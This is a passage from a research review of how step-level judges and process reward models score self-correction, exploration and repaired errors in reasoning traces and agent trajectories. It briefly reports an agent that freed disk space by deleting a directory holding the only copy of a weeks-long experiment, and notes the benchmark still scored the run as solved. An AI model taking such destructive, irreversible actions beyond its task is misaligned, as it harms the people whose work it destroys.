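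Yang and colleagues' paper also compares three PRMs to test more directly whether labels after the first mistake are what helps. They trained the first PRM on their full labels and the second on the same solutions cut off at the first error. The third also got labels only up to the first error, but with enough extra solutions to match the first PRM's number of labels. The table gives the share of problems for which each PRM picked a right answer.

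| Test | Candidates | Cut off at first error | Cut off, same number of labels | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 8 | 76.4% | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| MATH500 | 16 | 77.4% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| MATH500 | 32 | 77.6% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| MATH500 | 64 | 78.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 64 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 23.3% |

With equal numbers of labels, labelling later steps brings no consistent gain on MATH500. On the AIME, the full labels lead to two more correct answers out of 30. The safest reading is that labelling past the first mistake gets more training signal out of each solution, which is valuable when long solutions are expensive. It is still unclear whether examples of repairs teach the PRM something it can't learn from other labels. Choosing among finished answers is not a sensitive test of this, and the comparison omits the two tests where a difference would be expected, acceptance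 of repaired solutions and recall on correct steps.

A more basic problem with the F1 of 0.828 is that the test labels follow the same rules as the training labels, and o1 helped to produce them. A PRM trained under a different definition of a correct step loses points wherever the definitions differ, even if it applies its own consistently. In the runners example, for instance, a judge that looks only at the comparison within step 6 could reasonably pass that step. The experiments also cover only mathematics and use PRMs of 7 billion parameters, apart from one comparison at 14 billion.

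### Thinking traces and tidy answers

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long thinking trace for each problem, followed by a short, orderly response. Most PRMs were trained on texts like the response. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how well such PRMs evaluate thinking traces.

One test used a 72-billion-parameter version of the Qwen PRM to score traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini Flash Thinking on the same 1,000 problems. The average step scores for the two sources overlapped heavily. When the PRM scored only the final responses, it separated the sources more clearly. The overlap is weak evidence that the PRM judges thinking poorly, because nobody had established how much better one source's thinking was.

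In their other test, Zou and colleagues scored 59,000 Gemini traces with each of four PRMs and selected the 1,000 that each PRM scored highest. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each selection and measured the model's accuracy.

| Training examples chosen by | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.4% | 16.7% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 67.8% | 13.3% |
| Skywork PRM | 71.8% | 13.3% |
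| Qwen PRM, 7 billion parameters | 73.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen PRM, 72 billion parameters | 77.0% | 33.3% |
| The same PRM, scoring responses only | 77.8% | 36.7% |
| Human curators | 78.8% | 33.3% |

Selection by the Math-Shepherd PRM did slightly worse than random choice here and on the two other tests that Zou and colleagues used. The same PRM rejected most repaired solutions in Yang and colleagues' work, so it may have rejected the traces with the most self-correction here too, but Zou and colleagues don't report what the selected traces contained.

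They attribute the PRMs' difficulty to two features of thinking traces. The traces branch, for instance when a model assigns a wrong value to a variable, notices the inconsistency and goes back. They are also less coherent, with speculative remarks that lead nowhere and subgoals that recur. Comparing scores on the trace with scores on the response can't separate the effects of these two features from each other or from those of length and formatting. The 72-billion-parameter PRM was the only one they tested both ways, and switching to responses gained only four problems out of 500 on MATH500 and one out of 30 on the AIME.

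Zou and colleagues then trained a PRM specifically for thinking traces. Their target score for each step is a weighted average of its similarity to the final response, a quality rating from a strong language model such as GPT-4o, and its continuity with the previous step. The highest of the three gets the most weight.

This design could penalise backtracking. An abandoned idea won't resemble the final response, and a change of direction breaks continuity with the step before. Zou and colleagues say they added the quality rating partly to avoid over-penalising useful steps that don't match the response, but the rating only reduces the penalty. In an invented example, a sound but abandoned step that scores 0.2 for similarity, 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for continuity gets a combined score of about 0.54. A step of equal quality that survives into the response and scores 0.8 on the other two components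 gets about 0.84.

One of their printed traces contains such a step. The model is estimating the error in the energy stored by two capacitors. It first combines the uncertainties as a root of summed squares and gets 4.33 picofarads, then tries another method, adding them directly, and gets 6. The response uses only the 6. Both calculations follow recognised conventions, so a judge of correctness has no reason to mark down the first, but a similarity score penalises it.

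The new PRM chose good training examples despite any penalty this imposes. A model trained on its selection scored 84.8% on MATH500, six points above one trained on the human-curated set. The experiment doesn't show whether a score without the similarity and continuity terms would have done even better.

### Finding every mistake in a long solution

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a collection of 1,236 long solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and general reasoning. The solutions come from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Splitting at blank lines gave about 157 pieces per solution, too many for people to label one by one, so GPT-4 grouped them into an average of about 16 sections per solution, each covering one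 subtask.

Annotators with postgraduate degrees recorded whether each section tries a new strategy, whether it is useful, and whether it contains an error or correct reflection. The judge has to find all the sections with errors. This task is more demanding than ProcessBench, where only the first error matters, and it can in principle reveal a judge that marks every section after the first error as wrong.

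He and colleagues scored the judges by F1 on the erroneous sections, averaged over solutions. GPT-4-turbo scored highest, at 40.8. On average, it found 57% of the erroneous sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged contained an error. The Qwen PRM with 7 billion parameters scored 29.2, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 26.4. Reasoning models had no advantage as prompted judges. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4 and o1-preview 27.0, both below the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini at 37.8.

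As in Yang and colleagues' test, some judges were too harsh and others too lenient. When He and colleagues classified the failures of several prompted judges, they found that assuming the solution had no errors caused 53% of the failures by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 35% of those by o1-preview and only 9% of those by GPT-4o. In nearly all its other failures, GPT-4o flagged sound reasoning or gave the wrong location or description of an error.

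Yang and colleagues found that the Skywork PRM rejected 65% of right steps, but on DeltaBench it caught only 2.5% of the erroneous sections. Much of this apparent shift from strict to lenient is probably due to the threshold. He and colleagues flagged a section if its score fell more than one standard deviation below the PRM's average. If a PRM scores nearly everything close to zero, hardly any section can fall that far below. When they instead set the cut-off at the lowest 5% of all scores, the same PRM caught 46% of the erroneous sections. They preferred the standard-deviation cut-off because a fixed percentage forces every PRM to flag something, which makes weak PRMs look better than they are. A statement that a PRM "rejects" repaired reasoning is incomplete without the threshold used.

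DeltaBench doesn't directly measure how judges treat successful repairs. Before humans labelled the solutions, automated checks selected those likely to contain errors, so attempts that recovered and ended well are probably scarce. He and colleagues also don't report the judges' scores separately for sections with sound reflection, although the labels would allow it. Annotators marked whether a section contained any error. By that wording, a section that makes a mistake and fixes it a few lines later still counts as erroneous, so a judge gets credit for flagging it.

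Judges may also mark down a step that repairs a mistake because it contains hesitant words such as "wait" or "maybe". To test this directly, researchers could write the same correct step once confidently and once hesitantly, and compare the scores. Yang et al., Zou et al. and He et al. did not make that comparison. Their solutions differ in wording, length and correctness at once, so the low scores they found for reflective reasoning can't be attributed to hesitant wording. In the runners example, three consecutive steps open with "wait" and only one deserves credit, so a judge has to assess more than tone.

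### How much self-correction works

A judge that is sceptical of reflection would do little harm if most reflection were useless. The main evidence that it is comes from He et al., who write that about 67.8% of reflections in the collected solutions are useless. But in the chart behind that number, 67.8% is the share of solutions containing reflection in which none of it was effective.

The share of solutions with no effective reflection can differ a lot from the share of reflections that are useless. If seven solutions contain one useless reflection each and three contain four effective reflections each, 70% of the solutions have no effective reflection, but only 7 of the 19 reflections, or 37%, are useless. The share of useless reflections could also be higher than 67.8% if solutions with one effective reflection also contain many useless ones.

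The share of solutions without effective reflection was lowest for DeepSeek-R1, at 62.9%, and highest for Gemini, at 74.0%. By subject, it ranged from 65.0% in mathematics to 73.7% in the natural sciences. He and colleagues define an effective reflection as one that leads to the right answer. If a model correctly repaired a mistake in one section but failed the problem because of another mistake much later, the repair would not count. They say the count includes questions that the models answered correctly, but if most of the solutions failed, as the selection for errors suggests, the definition will make reflection look less effective than it is.

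The finding still matters, because much of what reads as self-correction changes nothing, and a judge that gave credit for every "let me check" would often be wrong. Annotators also considered 27% of the reasoning in an average solution not useful. But judges still shouldn't mark down the reflections that work. If anything, it becomes more important to distinguish them from the ones that don't.

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how often models recover from a bad start. They sampled 64 solutions to each of 60 AIME problems and defined the first step as everything up to the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach. They then made the model answer immediately after that step. If this early answer was wrong, the full solution was much less likely to reach the right answer. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1,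 final accuracy was 40 percentage points lower on average, and 43 points lower on the hardest problems.

A wrong early answer doesn't necessarily mean that the first step contains a mistake, because the model may have been cut off before it got far enough. So Liao and colleagues also planted errors. They took a conclusion that had reached the right answer, removed the sentences stating that answer, and changed it by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared. They put this text at the start of the model's thinking and let it continue from "Alternatively". The DeepSeek model finished with the right answer 94.8% of the time with the unaltered text, but only 28.5% of the time with the altered number. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

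So these small models usually failed to repair a planted mistake, but succeeded in a substantial minority of cases. Liao and colleagues got a similar result when they built the LaBoR benchmark from naturally occurring bad starts. They began with 495 first steps that had led to a wrong early answer, and let two DeepSeek models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, continue from each one. At least one model reached the right answer from 194 of them, or 39%. The benchmark excludes those cases, so its results describe only starts from which both models had failed to recover.

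On the benchmark's 53 problems, most models scored between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points lower, or about two to six problems, when they had to continue from the bad start instead of starting fresh. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved only 47.2% of the problems either way. A low score for an early mistake may therefore be a fair forecast of success for a small model but too low for a stronger model that recovers more often.

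Liao and colleagues also used step scores to abandon attempts early. For each problem they generated the first 512 tokens of 64 attempts, scored these openings with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, and continued only the best 16. A majority vote over the 16 finished attempts was about as accurate as a vote over all 64, with average changes between −0.1 and +1.1 points across four models, and used less than 30% of the tokens. Some of the discarded attempts would presumably have recovered, but with 16 others still running, losing them had little effect on the vote's accuracy.

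## Tests on agent trajectories

A maths problem usually contains everything the model needs to solve it. An agent has to open files, run searches and try commands to find out what its environment contains, and some of these actions fail or turn up nothing. Even a good trajectory therefore includes steps that make no direct progress. An agent's actions also change things outside the trajectory, so it can't always undo a mistake.

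### Repairing the task and undoing the harm

An agent can remove a wrong edit by reverting it, but some mistakes do harm that a later step can't undo. If an agent emails a contract to the wrong client and then to the right one, it completes the task, but the wrong client still has the contract. This problem doesn't arise in written mathematics because a wrong claim does no harm once it is retracted.

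*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case. An agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The build then succeeded, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. But the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation. A judge is right to give the deletion a low score even though the run ended in success.

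The same case is an argument for exploration, because looking through the directory first might have saved the experiment, even though it would have contributed nothing to the build. A judge that penalizes this kind of step discourages one of the easiest ways to protect against irreversible mistakes.

In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) propose recording the kind of mistake separately from its consequence. The kinds include a wrong tool, a wrong argument and a misread observation. The consequence can be an unsafe side effect, a privacy leak, a wrong final state, an unnecessary cost or nothing. The misdirected email would be a wrong argument with a privacy leak, and the second email changes neither entry. The reverted edit would have only an unnecessary cost. A single score per step can't distinguish these two cases unless its size depends on the harm.

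### Three labels for an agent's steps

AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues, is the most direct test of how judges treat exploratory steps. It contains trajectories from five models on 200 tasks, 50 from each of four older benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (research questions that require web browsing), BFCL (multi-turn tool use) and τ²-bench (customer service conversations).

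Two people independently labelled each step and agreed on 89.1% of them. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them, so Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 of the trajectories without suggestions. This group agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps.

The scheme labels each step +1 (effective), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (harmful). Its error-propagation rule is much like the one Yang and colleagues use for long reasoning, but the −1 labels also end when the agent moves on to a subtask that doesn't depend on the mistake. Under the judges' prompt, a wrong statement can also get 0 if nothing later relies on it.

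The coding agent would get 0 for reading the irrelevant file, −1 for the wrong edit and +1 for the revert. The test run between the edit and the revert is harder to label. It follows from the wrong edit, so the propagation rule could give it −1, but the agent also learns from it that the edit was wrong. The check in the counting problem was hard to label for the same reason.

The scheme also cannot record how bad a mistake is. Deleting the only copy of an experiment gets the same −1 as misreading a search result, and if the agent then moves on to an independent subtask, its next steps can get +1 again.

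Fan and colleagues had 20 language models label every step of the trajectories. The best judge, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with thinking enabled, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, not far below the agreement between the two groups of humans. The best open model, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, reached 68.5%. Finding the first mistake was harder, and the best judge located it, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of trajectories. The judges' accuracy at this fell by 11 to 22 percentage points for the longest quarter of trajectories in each task set.

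Neutral steps were the hardest to label. Fan and colleagues charted the errors of the best judge and the best open model, and both most often mislabeled neutral steps as positive. These judges rated exploration too highly, which counts against the claim that judges generally penalize it. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent uses what it found or never comes back to it.

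This result has limits. The judges' prompt described exploration as acceptable and included a label for it, so judges may be harsher under other instructions. The neutral label also covers redundant restatements and tool calls that failed for outside reasons, so not all neutral steps are exploration. The shares and average lengths that Fan and colleagues report imply that about 5% of all steps are neutral, so a judge could mislabel every neutral step and lose only about five points of overall accuracy.

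Some judges made the opposite error. Fan and colleagues list "overthinking" among the common failures, where a judge marks a correct step as wrong because it has read too much into a rule or imagined a constraint. They also found that judges have trouble telling acceptable exploration (0) from redundant attempts (−1) and from an exhaustive search that the task requires (+1). They give no counts for either failure, so we can't tell how often these failures lowered the score of a useful exploratory step.

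Scoring agents by their share of correct steps can also put persistent agents at a disadvantage, even when the labels are accurate. The smallest of the five agent models, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before it could accumulate more errors.

### Choosing among attempts with and without error propagation

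Fan and colleagues also tested whether the propagation rule makes step labels more useful. For each GAIA problem, a judge chose one of eight attempts. It first picked out the attempts it thought had succeeded, then used its step labels to choose among them. The test compared labels made under the propagation rule with labels made by judging each step independently. The table also gives the result when the judge ignored step labels and took the first attempt it thought had succeeded.

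| Judge | No step labels | With error propagation | Each step judged independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% | 52.8% |

Dropping the rule helped the weakest judge and hurt the other two, for which independent step labels were worse than no step labels. Fan and colleagues conclude that error propagation can help when the judge reliably recognises which later steps an error has spoiled.

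An invented example shows why the rule could matter for repaired mistakes. Two agents each take ten steps to research a person, and at step 3 both pick someone else with the same name. The first agent never notices, while the second notices at step 5 and starts again with the right person. All their other work is competent. The judge ranks attempts by their share of positive steps.

| Attempt | Positive steps, with error propagation | Positive steps, judged independently |
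|---|---|---|
| Never corrected | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Corrected at step 5 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Independent judging gives both attempts the same score, because each step of competent research on the wrong person looks fine on its own. Error propagation gives the agent that corrected itself a clearly higher score. But if the judge gets one verdict wrong and misses the correction at step 5, the second attempt also falls to 2 of 10. A judge that often misses corrections might therefore do better without the rule, which would fit the result for DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, since Fan and colleagues don't say how many attempts contained repairs.

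The differences are also small in absolute terms. All the percentages fit a test set of 53 problems, which would mean two more problems solved for DeepSeek-V3.2, seven fewer for its thinking version and three fewer for Gemini. Only the drop of seven looks large enough to take seriously, and even that comes from one judge on one set of attempts.

### Instructions to flag inefficiency

Judges in other tests had stricter instructions. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), language models flagged errors in the work of customer service agents and data-science coding agents. The prompt told the judge to flag any inefficient or unnecessary step as an error, such as a needless repeat of an action. The judge saw only the trajectory up to the step it was judging. Data scientists who could see the whole trajectory then checked each flag.

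The reviewers decided that 287 of the 1,131 flags, about 25%, should not have been raised. For the coding agents, they rejected 24 of 127. In one printed example, the judge flags a reasonable intermediate step in a coding task too early. The rejection rate depended heavily on the judge. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ran with low reasoning effort, the reviewers rejected 41% of its flags, compared with 16% at high effort.

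These figures don't measure a penalty on exploration, because Pisupati and colleagues didn't record what kind of step each rejected flag concerned. The penalty could also be present among the flags the reviewers approved. If a judge flags a lookup as unnecessary and the instructions call unnecessary lookups errors, a reviewer may well agree. The reviewers looked only at flagged steps, so the figures can't show how often a judge flags a sound step.

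Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) measured false alarms more directly, on trajectories known to be clean. It simulates a customer support desk where a scripted agent handles refund requests by following a fixed, correct six-step procedure. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each.

When told to check every step, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged none of the 100 clean runs, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged all of them. The Llama model also flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but that detection rate is worthless because it flagged clean runs just as readily. The Qwen model flagged 33 of the clean runs when it saw only the customer's request and the final reply.

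The clean runs contain no detours, failed attempts or repairs, so a perfect score on them doesn't show that a judge tolerates exploration. Mohammadi also let a Qwen model act as the agent in 60 episodes, which are closer to real work. A rule-based checker passed 47 of these. The step-checking judge flagged four of the 47, all of which contained a repeated call. The judge may have punished harmless repeats, or it may have been right, since the checker can't detect every kind of fault.

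In one type of planted fault, the agent looks up the order a second time when it should be reading the refund policy, but the refund and the reply still come out right. The 14-billion-parameter model flagged all 50 of these runs when Mohammadi told it to check each step, but only six when it was shown the same steps and asked to judge the reply. Reading the policy was part of the procedure, so flagging the omission is legitimate. Still, the comparison suggests that whether a judge penalises a redundant lookup depends a lot on its instructions.

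### Judging against one route

Another way to judge a trajectory is to compare it with a reference solution. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSTEER*, argue that this penalises valid exploration, because many tasks have several valid solutions and an agent's may not match the reference. They also object to scoring steps in isolation, because ordinary retries and harmless observations become noise without the context of the task.

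Mohammadi's support desk offers a small test of the first objection. After the main experiment, he wrote a rule requiring tool calls to follow a set order. On scripted runs, the rule caught all 50 that repeated the order lookup and flagged none of the clean ones. But when a model chose the actions, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 episodes that the ordinary checker had passed. Some of those agents may have skipped a step that the procedure required, so the 27 may not all be false alarms.

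Shi and colleagues replace the single reference with a graph of milestones. A language model writes several plans for the task, and a milestone stays in the graph only if most of the valid plans contain it. When the agent reaches a milestone, a judge scores the whole stretch of work that led there, including failed attempts and adjustments. Recovery is one of the seven qualities it can score. An agent can therefore fail and try again within a stretch without getting a separate low score for the failure.

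They tested the method on ToolSandbox, a tool-use benchmark, and on SWE-bench Pro, where agents fix problems in software repositories. Their main measure is how clearly an evaluator separates four agent models. Compared with judging each trajectory as a whole, the new method raised this separation from 0.027 to 0.050 on ToolSandbox and from 0.032 to 0.086 on SWE-bench Pro. This measure doesn't capture how often exploration gets an unfair score, because an evaluator that consistently punished exploration could also separate the models well if some of them explored more than others.

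The method may also bring back some of the penalty it was designed to remove. It can stop an attempt early, and one trigger is a run of actions that reach no new milestone. Early stopping saved 17.74% of steps on ToolSandbox and 8.40% on SWE-bench Pro, but this trigger could also cut off a long but necessary search, or a valid but unusual route that bypasses a milestone most of the plans contained.

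### Marking only the unrecoverable mistake

In each failed trajectory, Mazaheri and Mazaheri mark only the "critical step", which they define as the first decision that introduces an unrecoverable error. This definition excludes mistakes that the agent later repairs, as well as harmless exploration.

It is hard to know which errors are unrecoverable. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, counts an error as unrecoverable if the agent was not observed to recover from it. This doesn't prove that recovery was impossible, since a more capable agent might have recovered from the same position. The label therefore depends partly on the agent's ability, just as Monte Carlo labels depend on the model that writes the continuations.

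Mazaheri and Mazaheri asked eight models to find the critical step in 400 short synthetic trajectories. The models picked the exact step only 9% to 15% of the time but came within one step 77% to 94% of the time. The likely cause is a difference in convention, since some models chose the observation that revealed the error, while the labels mark the decision that caused it. One language model wrote all the trajectories and labels, and no human validated them, so the results are weak evidence about real agents.

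An error of one step could still matter if the scores were used as rewards. When an agent repairs a mistake, it often detects the problem in the very next step, and a judge that is one step late would mark that step as the mistake.

### Repaired and unrepaired errors

Several recent datasets record whether the agent repaired each error. The annotation rules in *ReTerm* (2026), a training method for terminal agents, count an error as "recovered" only if the trajectory shows the error, the corrective action and later evidence that the correction worked. An attempted fix, the agent's own claim of success and success on the whole task are not sufficient evidence. An error can still count as recovered if the task later fails for another reason. The rules don't treat routine exploration as an error.

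*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) applies a similar distinction to 1,259 trajectories of agents that use websites and desktop applications. In one, an agent searching for a flight from Seattle clicks the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA" there. It recognises the problem at the next step, and three steps later it reopens the airline's site to resume the search. First-error labelling would stop at the misplaced click and leave out the recovery.

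The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%. The share was 55% on the desktop and browser tasks from one source and 33% on the web tasks from another, though the two sources also used different agents. A judge that treats everything after an error as wrong would therefore misjudge what followed about half of these errors.

In 172 of the 725 repairs, Duan and colleagues found no point at which the agent visibly recognised its error. In one example, an agent already knows which of two products meets the requirements but keeps switching between their pages. It eventually selects the right one and carries on without mentioning the wasted steps. A judge that ends the penalty only when the agent explicitly admits its error would miss repairs like this. Fan and colleagues' prompt allows for them, since the penalty also ends when a step no longer depends on the wrong assumption and resumes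 progress. But the judge then has to work out for itself whether the step still depends on that assumption.

Duan and colleagues use their labels to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent will recover without help. The predictor is given up to five recent steps and no later ones. Their method achieves an average relative improvement of 9.02% over the best earlier method, on a measure that gives equal weight to recovered and unrecovered errors. Such predictions are useful for deciding when to interrupt an agent, but predicting a recovery is a different task from recognising a repair after the agent has made it.

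Rahman and colleagues report a lower recovery rate. In their 2,518 trajectories from software engineering, terminal use and bioinformatics, agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5% of the runs that contained one. Much of the gap from 52% could come from how recovery is defined. Duan and colleagues count a repair as soon as the agent has resolved the particular error, whereas Rahman and colleagues require the whole task to succeed. Their measure therefore excludes agents that fix their first mistake but fail because of a second, and includes agents that succeed without ever noticing their mistake.

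Two of their labeling rules limit the penalty on exploration. A step can be an error only if it changes something, so reading a file never counts. The annotators also had to judge each step on what the agent knew at the time. Trying out a change can count as an error only if it was wrong given the evidence available then and led the task away from any path to a solution.

Rahman and colleagues then asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each trajectory. The best result was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on terminal use. Both are far below the 65.8% that the best judge reached on AgentProcessBench, but these trajectories are much longer, averaging around 30 steps against 8.5. Every model was biased, some towards flagging correct runs and others towards missing real failures. A judge that seldom finds the mistake will probably also have trouble recognising its repair,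 but this test can't confirm that because it covers only the first mistake.

Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labels of this kind, and it did better than all six. Using it to choose among several attempts by an agent raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software engineering. The gains show that a small trained judge can pick out good attempts, but not how it scores attempts that went wrong and recovered.

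## Letting the judge read what came after the step

Hindsight judging means scoring a step after the attempt is over, when the judge can read the steps that followed instead of guessing at the consequences. The table compares this with judging from two smaller inputs: the step alone, and the prefix, which is the task plus everything up to and including the step.

| Step | Step alone | Prefix | Whole trajectory |
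|---|---|---|---|
| Counting problem, step 3: the count is 83 | Looks right, since 50 + 33 = 83 | Wrong, because the sum counts multiples of 6 twice | Wrong, and later repaired |
| Counting problem, step 4: the check on 1 to 6 | The list is right, but "the same method" could mean anything | True, and it exposes a real mistake | It led to the correction |
| Coding agent reads a file | Nothing to object to | A sensible or a foolish place to look | The fix didn't need the file |

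A careful judge can reject step 3 and approve step 4 from the prefix alone. It needs the later steps only to know whether the check corrected the answer, because a model could notice the double count and still answer 83. The judge can also tell from the prefix whether opening the file was reasonable, but it needs the file's contents, and sometimes the eventual fix, to know that the file was irrelevant.

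In principle, a judge needs to see later steps only when its verdict depends on a step's consequences. But real judges also miss things that the prefix already settles, and later steps can help them notice. Much of the measured benefit of hindsight seems to come from this.

### A mistake and its repair, scored twice

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same six judges either the prefix or the whole trajectory. The judges were "decision models", language models set up to answer with a choice or a score instead of text. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, and the judges estimated whether each action contributed usefully to the goal.

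In one trajectory, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out, heated it and put it back. These are some of the scores from JEV, a commercial decision model:

| Action | Prefix | Prefix and the environment's reply | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Take the mug out | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
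| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

When the judge sees only the prefix, it rewards the mistake and marks down the repair, as critics of step-level judges complain. Adding the reply to the action makes this worse, presumably because the reply confirms that the mug is now in the cabinet. Showing the whole trajectory corrects most of the scores, but the mistake still gets 0.60 and the action that undoes it only 0.50.

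The prefix contained enough to show that the mug was cold and that the task asked for a heated one. JEV has the same weakness when it chooses the actions itself. In 116 situations where an agent stood at the destination with an object it still had to clean, heat or cool, JEV put 63.8% of its probability on placing the object and 14.6% on actions towards the missing step. When Liu and colleagues removed the placement from the stated goal, the probability on actions towards the missing step rose to 77.6%. JEV could identify the missing step, but favoured the easier goal of placing the object when both were in the task.

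The mug is one selected example. Over 167 successful trajectories that continued from such situations, JEV's average score for the first action rose from 0.41 with the prefix to 0.59 with the whole trajectory, and the other five judges also gave higher scores. All these trajectories ended well, so part of the rise could come from judges giving higher scores to any step that precedes a success.

### Lucky endings and fruitless searches

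Suppose the directory the agent deleted to free disk space had happened to hold only temporary files. The decision would have been just as reckless, but the trajectory would show a successful build and no damage. A judge given only the prefix would be better placed to object than one that was also given the outcome.

Knowing the outcome can bias people's judgments too. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) summarises research, going back to 1975, in which people who had learned an outcome gave inflated estimates of how likely it had been. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a related bias in language-model judges called "fallacy oversight", where a judge ignores faulty reasoning because the final result is correct.

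The question a hindsight judge is asked affects how much the ending influences its scores. Liu and colleagues compared two questions on 462 trajectories, both with the whole trajectory visible. One asked for the probability that the task would succeed after the action, which has the same answer at every step once the judge knows the ending. The other asked whether the action had contributed. On the first question, JEV scored actions that achieved a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions in the same trajectory that changed nothing and revealed nothing new. On the second, the difference was 0.36.

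A small agent trained on the scores completed 82.9% of the household tasks when JEV judged contributions and 69.3% when JEV judged success. An agent that an earlier paper had trained on outcome rewards alone completed 72.8%, so training with a hindsight judge of success did worse than training without a step-level judge.

In Mohammadi's support-desk test, the judge's instructions mattered only for redundant lookups and invented arguments, but the judge had to see the steps to catch any fault that left the reply unchanged. A comparison that changes both the instructions and what the judge sees can't show how much of the gain is due to hindsight.

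Asking about contributions doesn't remove the influence of luck, though. Liu and colleagues hid the success labels, but a judge can often infer success from the last actions. They don't report a direct test, which would attach a lucky ending and an unlucky one to the same risky action and compare the action's scores. Their judges also made many ordinary errors. If a trajectory contained three useless actions, for example, those actions should have received the judge's three lowest scores. By this measure, even the best of the six judges missed 51% of the useless actions.

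But a judge that sees later steps can mark down a sensible search because it found nothing. In *DENSE* (2026), a method for learning from past agent trajectories, the judge receives the complete trajectory and labels all the actions in one pass. Under the scoring prompt, an action's label should reflect whether later events made it redundant, undid it or invalidated it, even if it looked reasonable at the time. Reading the irrelevant file would therefore probably count as redundant, however sensible it was.

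*TrajEvolve* (2026), a training method for agents, tests a step by experiment instead of asking a judge. It removes the step from a successful trajectory and replays the remaining actions. If the task now fails, it labels the step "necessary". Otherwise, it labels the step "redundant" and gives it no credit. In one of the paper's examples, where the task is to put a clean knife on a side table, four actions that worked get no credit.

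This test misses the value of information, since the replay repeats actions that the agent may have chosen only because of what it had learned. In the counting problem, we can delete step 4 and still subtract 16 from 83 to get 67, so step 4 looks redundant, even though the model probably wouldn't have subtracted anything without it. Reverting the coding agent's wrong edit can also look redundant, because once the test has removed the edit, there is nothing to undo.

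*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly asks how necessary each action was, given that the attempt succeeded, and reduces the credit for actions that look irrelevant. *TRCA* (2026) points out that some hindsight methods also rely on successful examples, which are scarce early in training.

A judge can read the ending and still assess a decision by what the agent knew at the time. Rahman and colleagues gave their human annotators a rule like this. Under such a rule, later events can show that an action was harmful without making it negligent, and a reasonable search isn't a mistake just because it found nothing.

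### Taking credit away from the original mistake

Hindsight makes a judge more lenient toward the repair itself, as the mug example shows, but it can make the judge harsher on the original mistake, because a later correction is good evidence that something was wrong.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, use this evidence to clean up Monte Carlo labels, which can call step 3 right because a continuation repaired it. Their "reflection-aware label correction" works as follows:

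1. A language model writes eight continuations from the step.
2. For each continuation that reaches the right answer, a judge reads the problem, the earlier steps, the step in question and the continuation.
3. If the continuation corrected a flaw that began in that step, the continuation counts as a failure for that step.
4. The step is labelled right only if at least one success remains.

For step 3, a continuation that corrects the error by subtracting the 16 multiples of 6 no longer counts as a success. For step 5, a continuation that states the answer still counts, because step 5 has no error to correct. The method therefore removes undeserved credit from the mistake in step 3 without changing the label of the repair in step 5.

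The judge has to be fairly reliable, because a single missed correction is enough to label the step right. Suppose 30% of continuations repair step 3 and the judge catches four out of five repairs. The share of continuations that still count as successes falls to 6%, but with eight continuations the chance of a "right" label is still 39%. Without the judge, it would be 94%. (The rates are invented.)

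Jia and colleagues object to Monte Carlo labels because they make a step's score depend on what comes after it. Xie and colleagues agree that correctness is a property of the step itself, whichever model continues from it, but they use the continuation as evidence about the step. A later repair can therefore help reveal a mistake, but it doesn't make the mistaken step correct.

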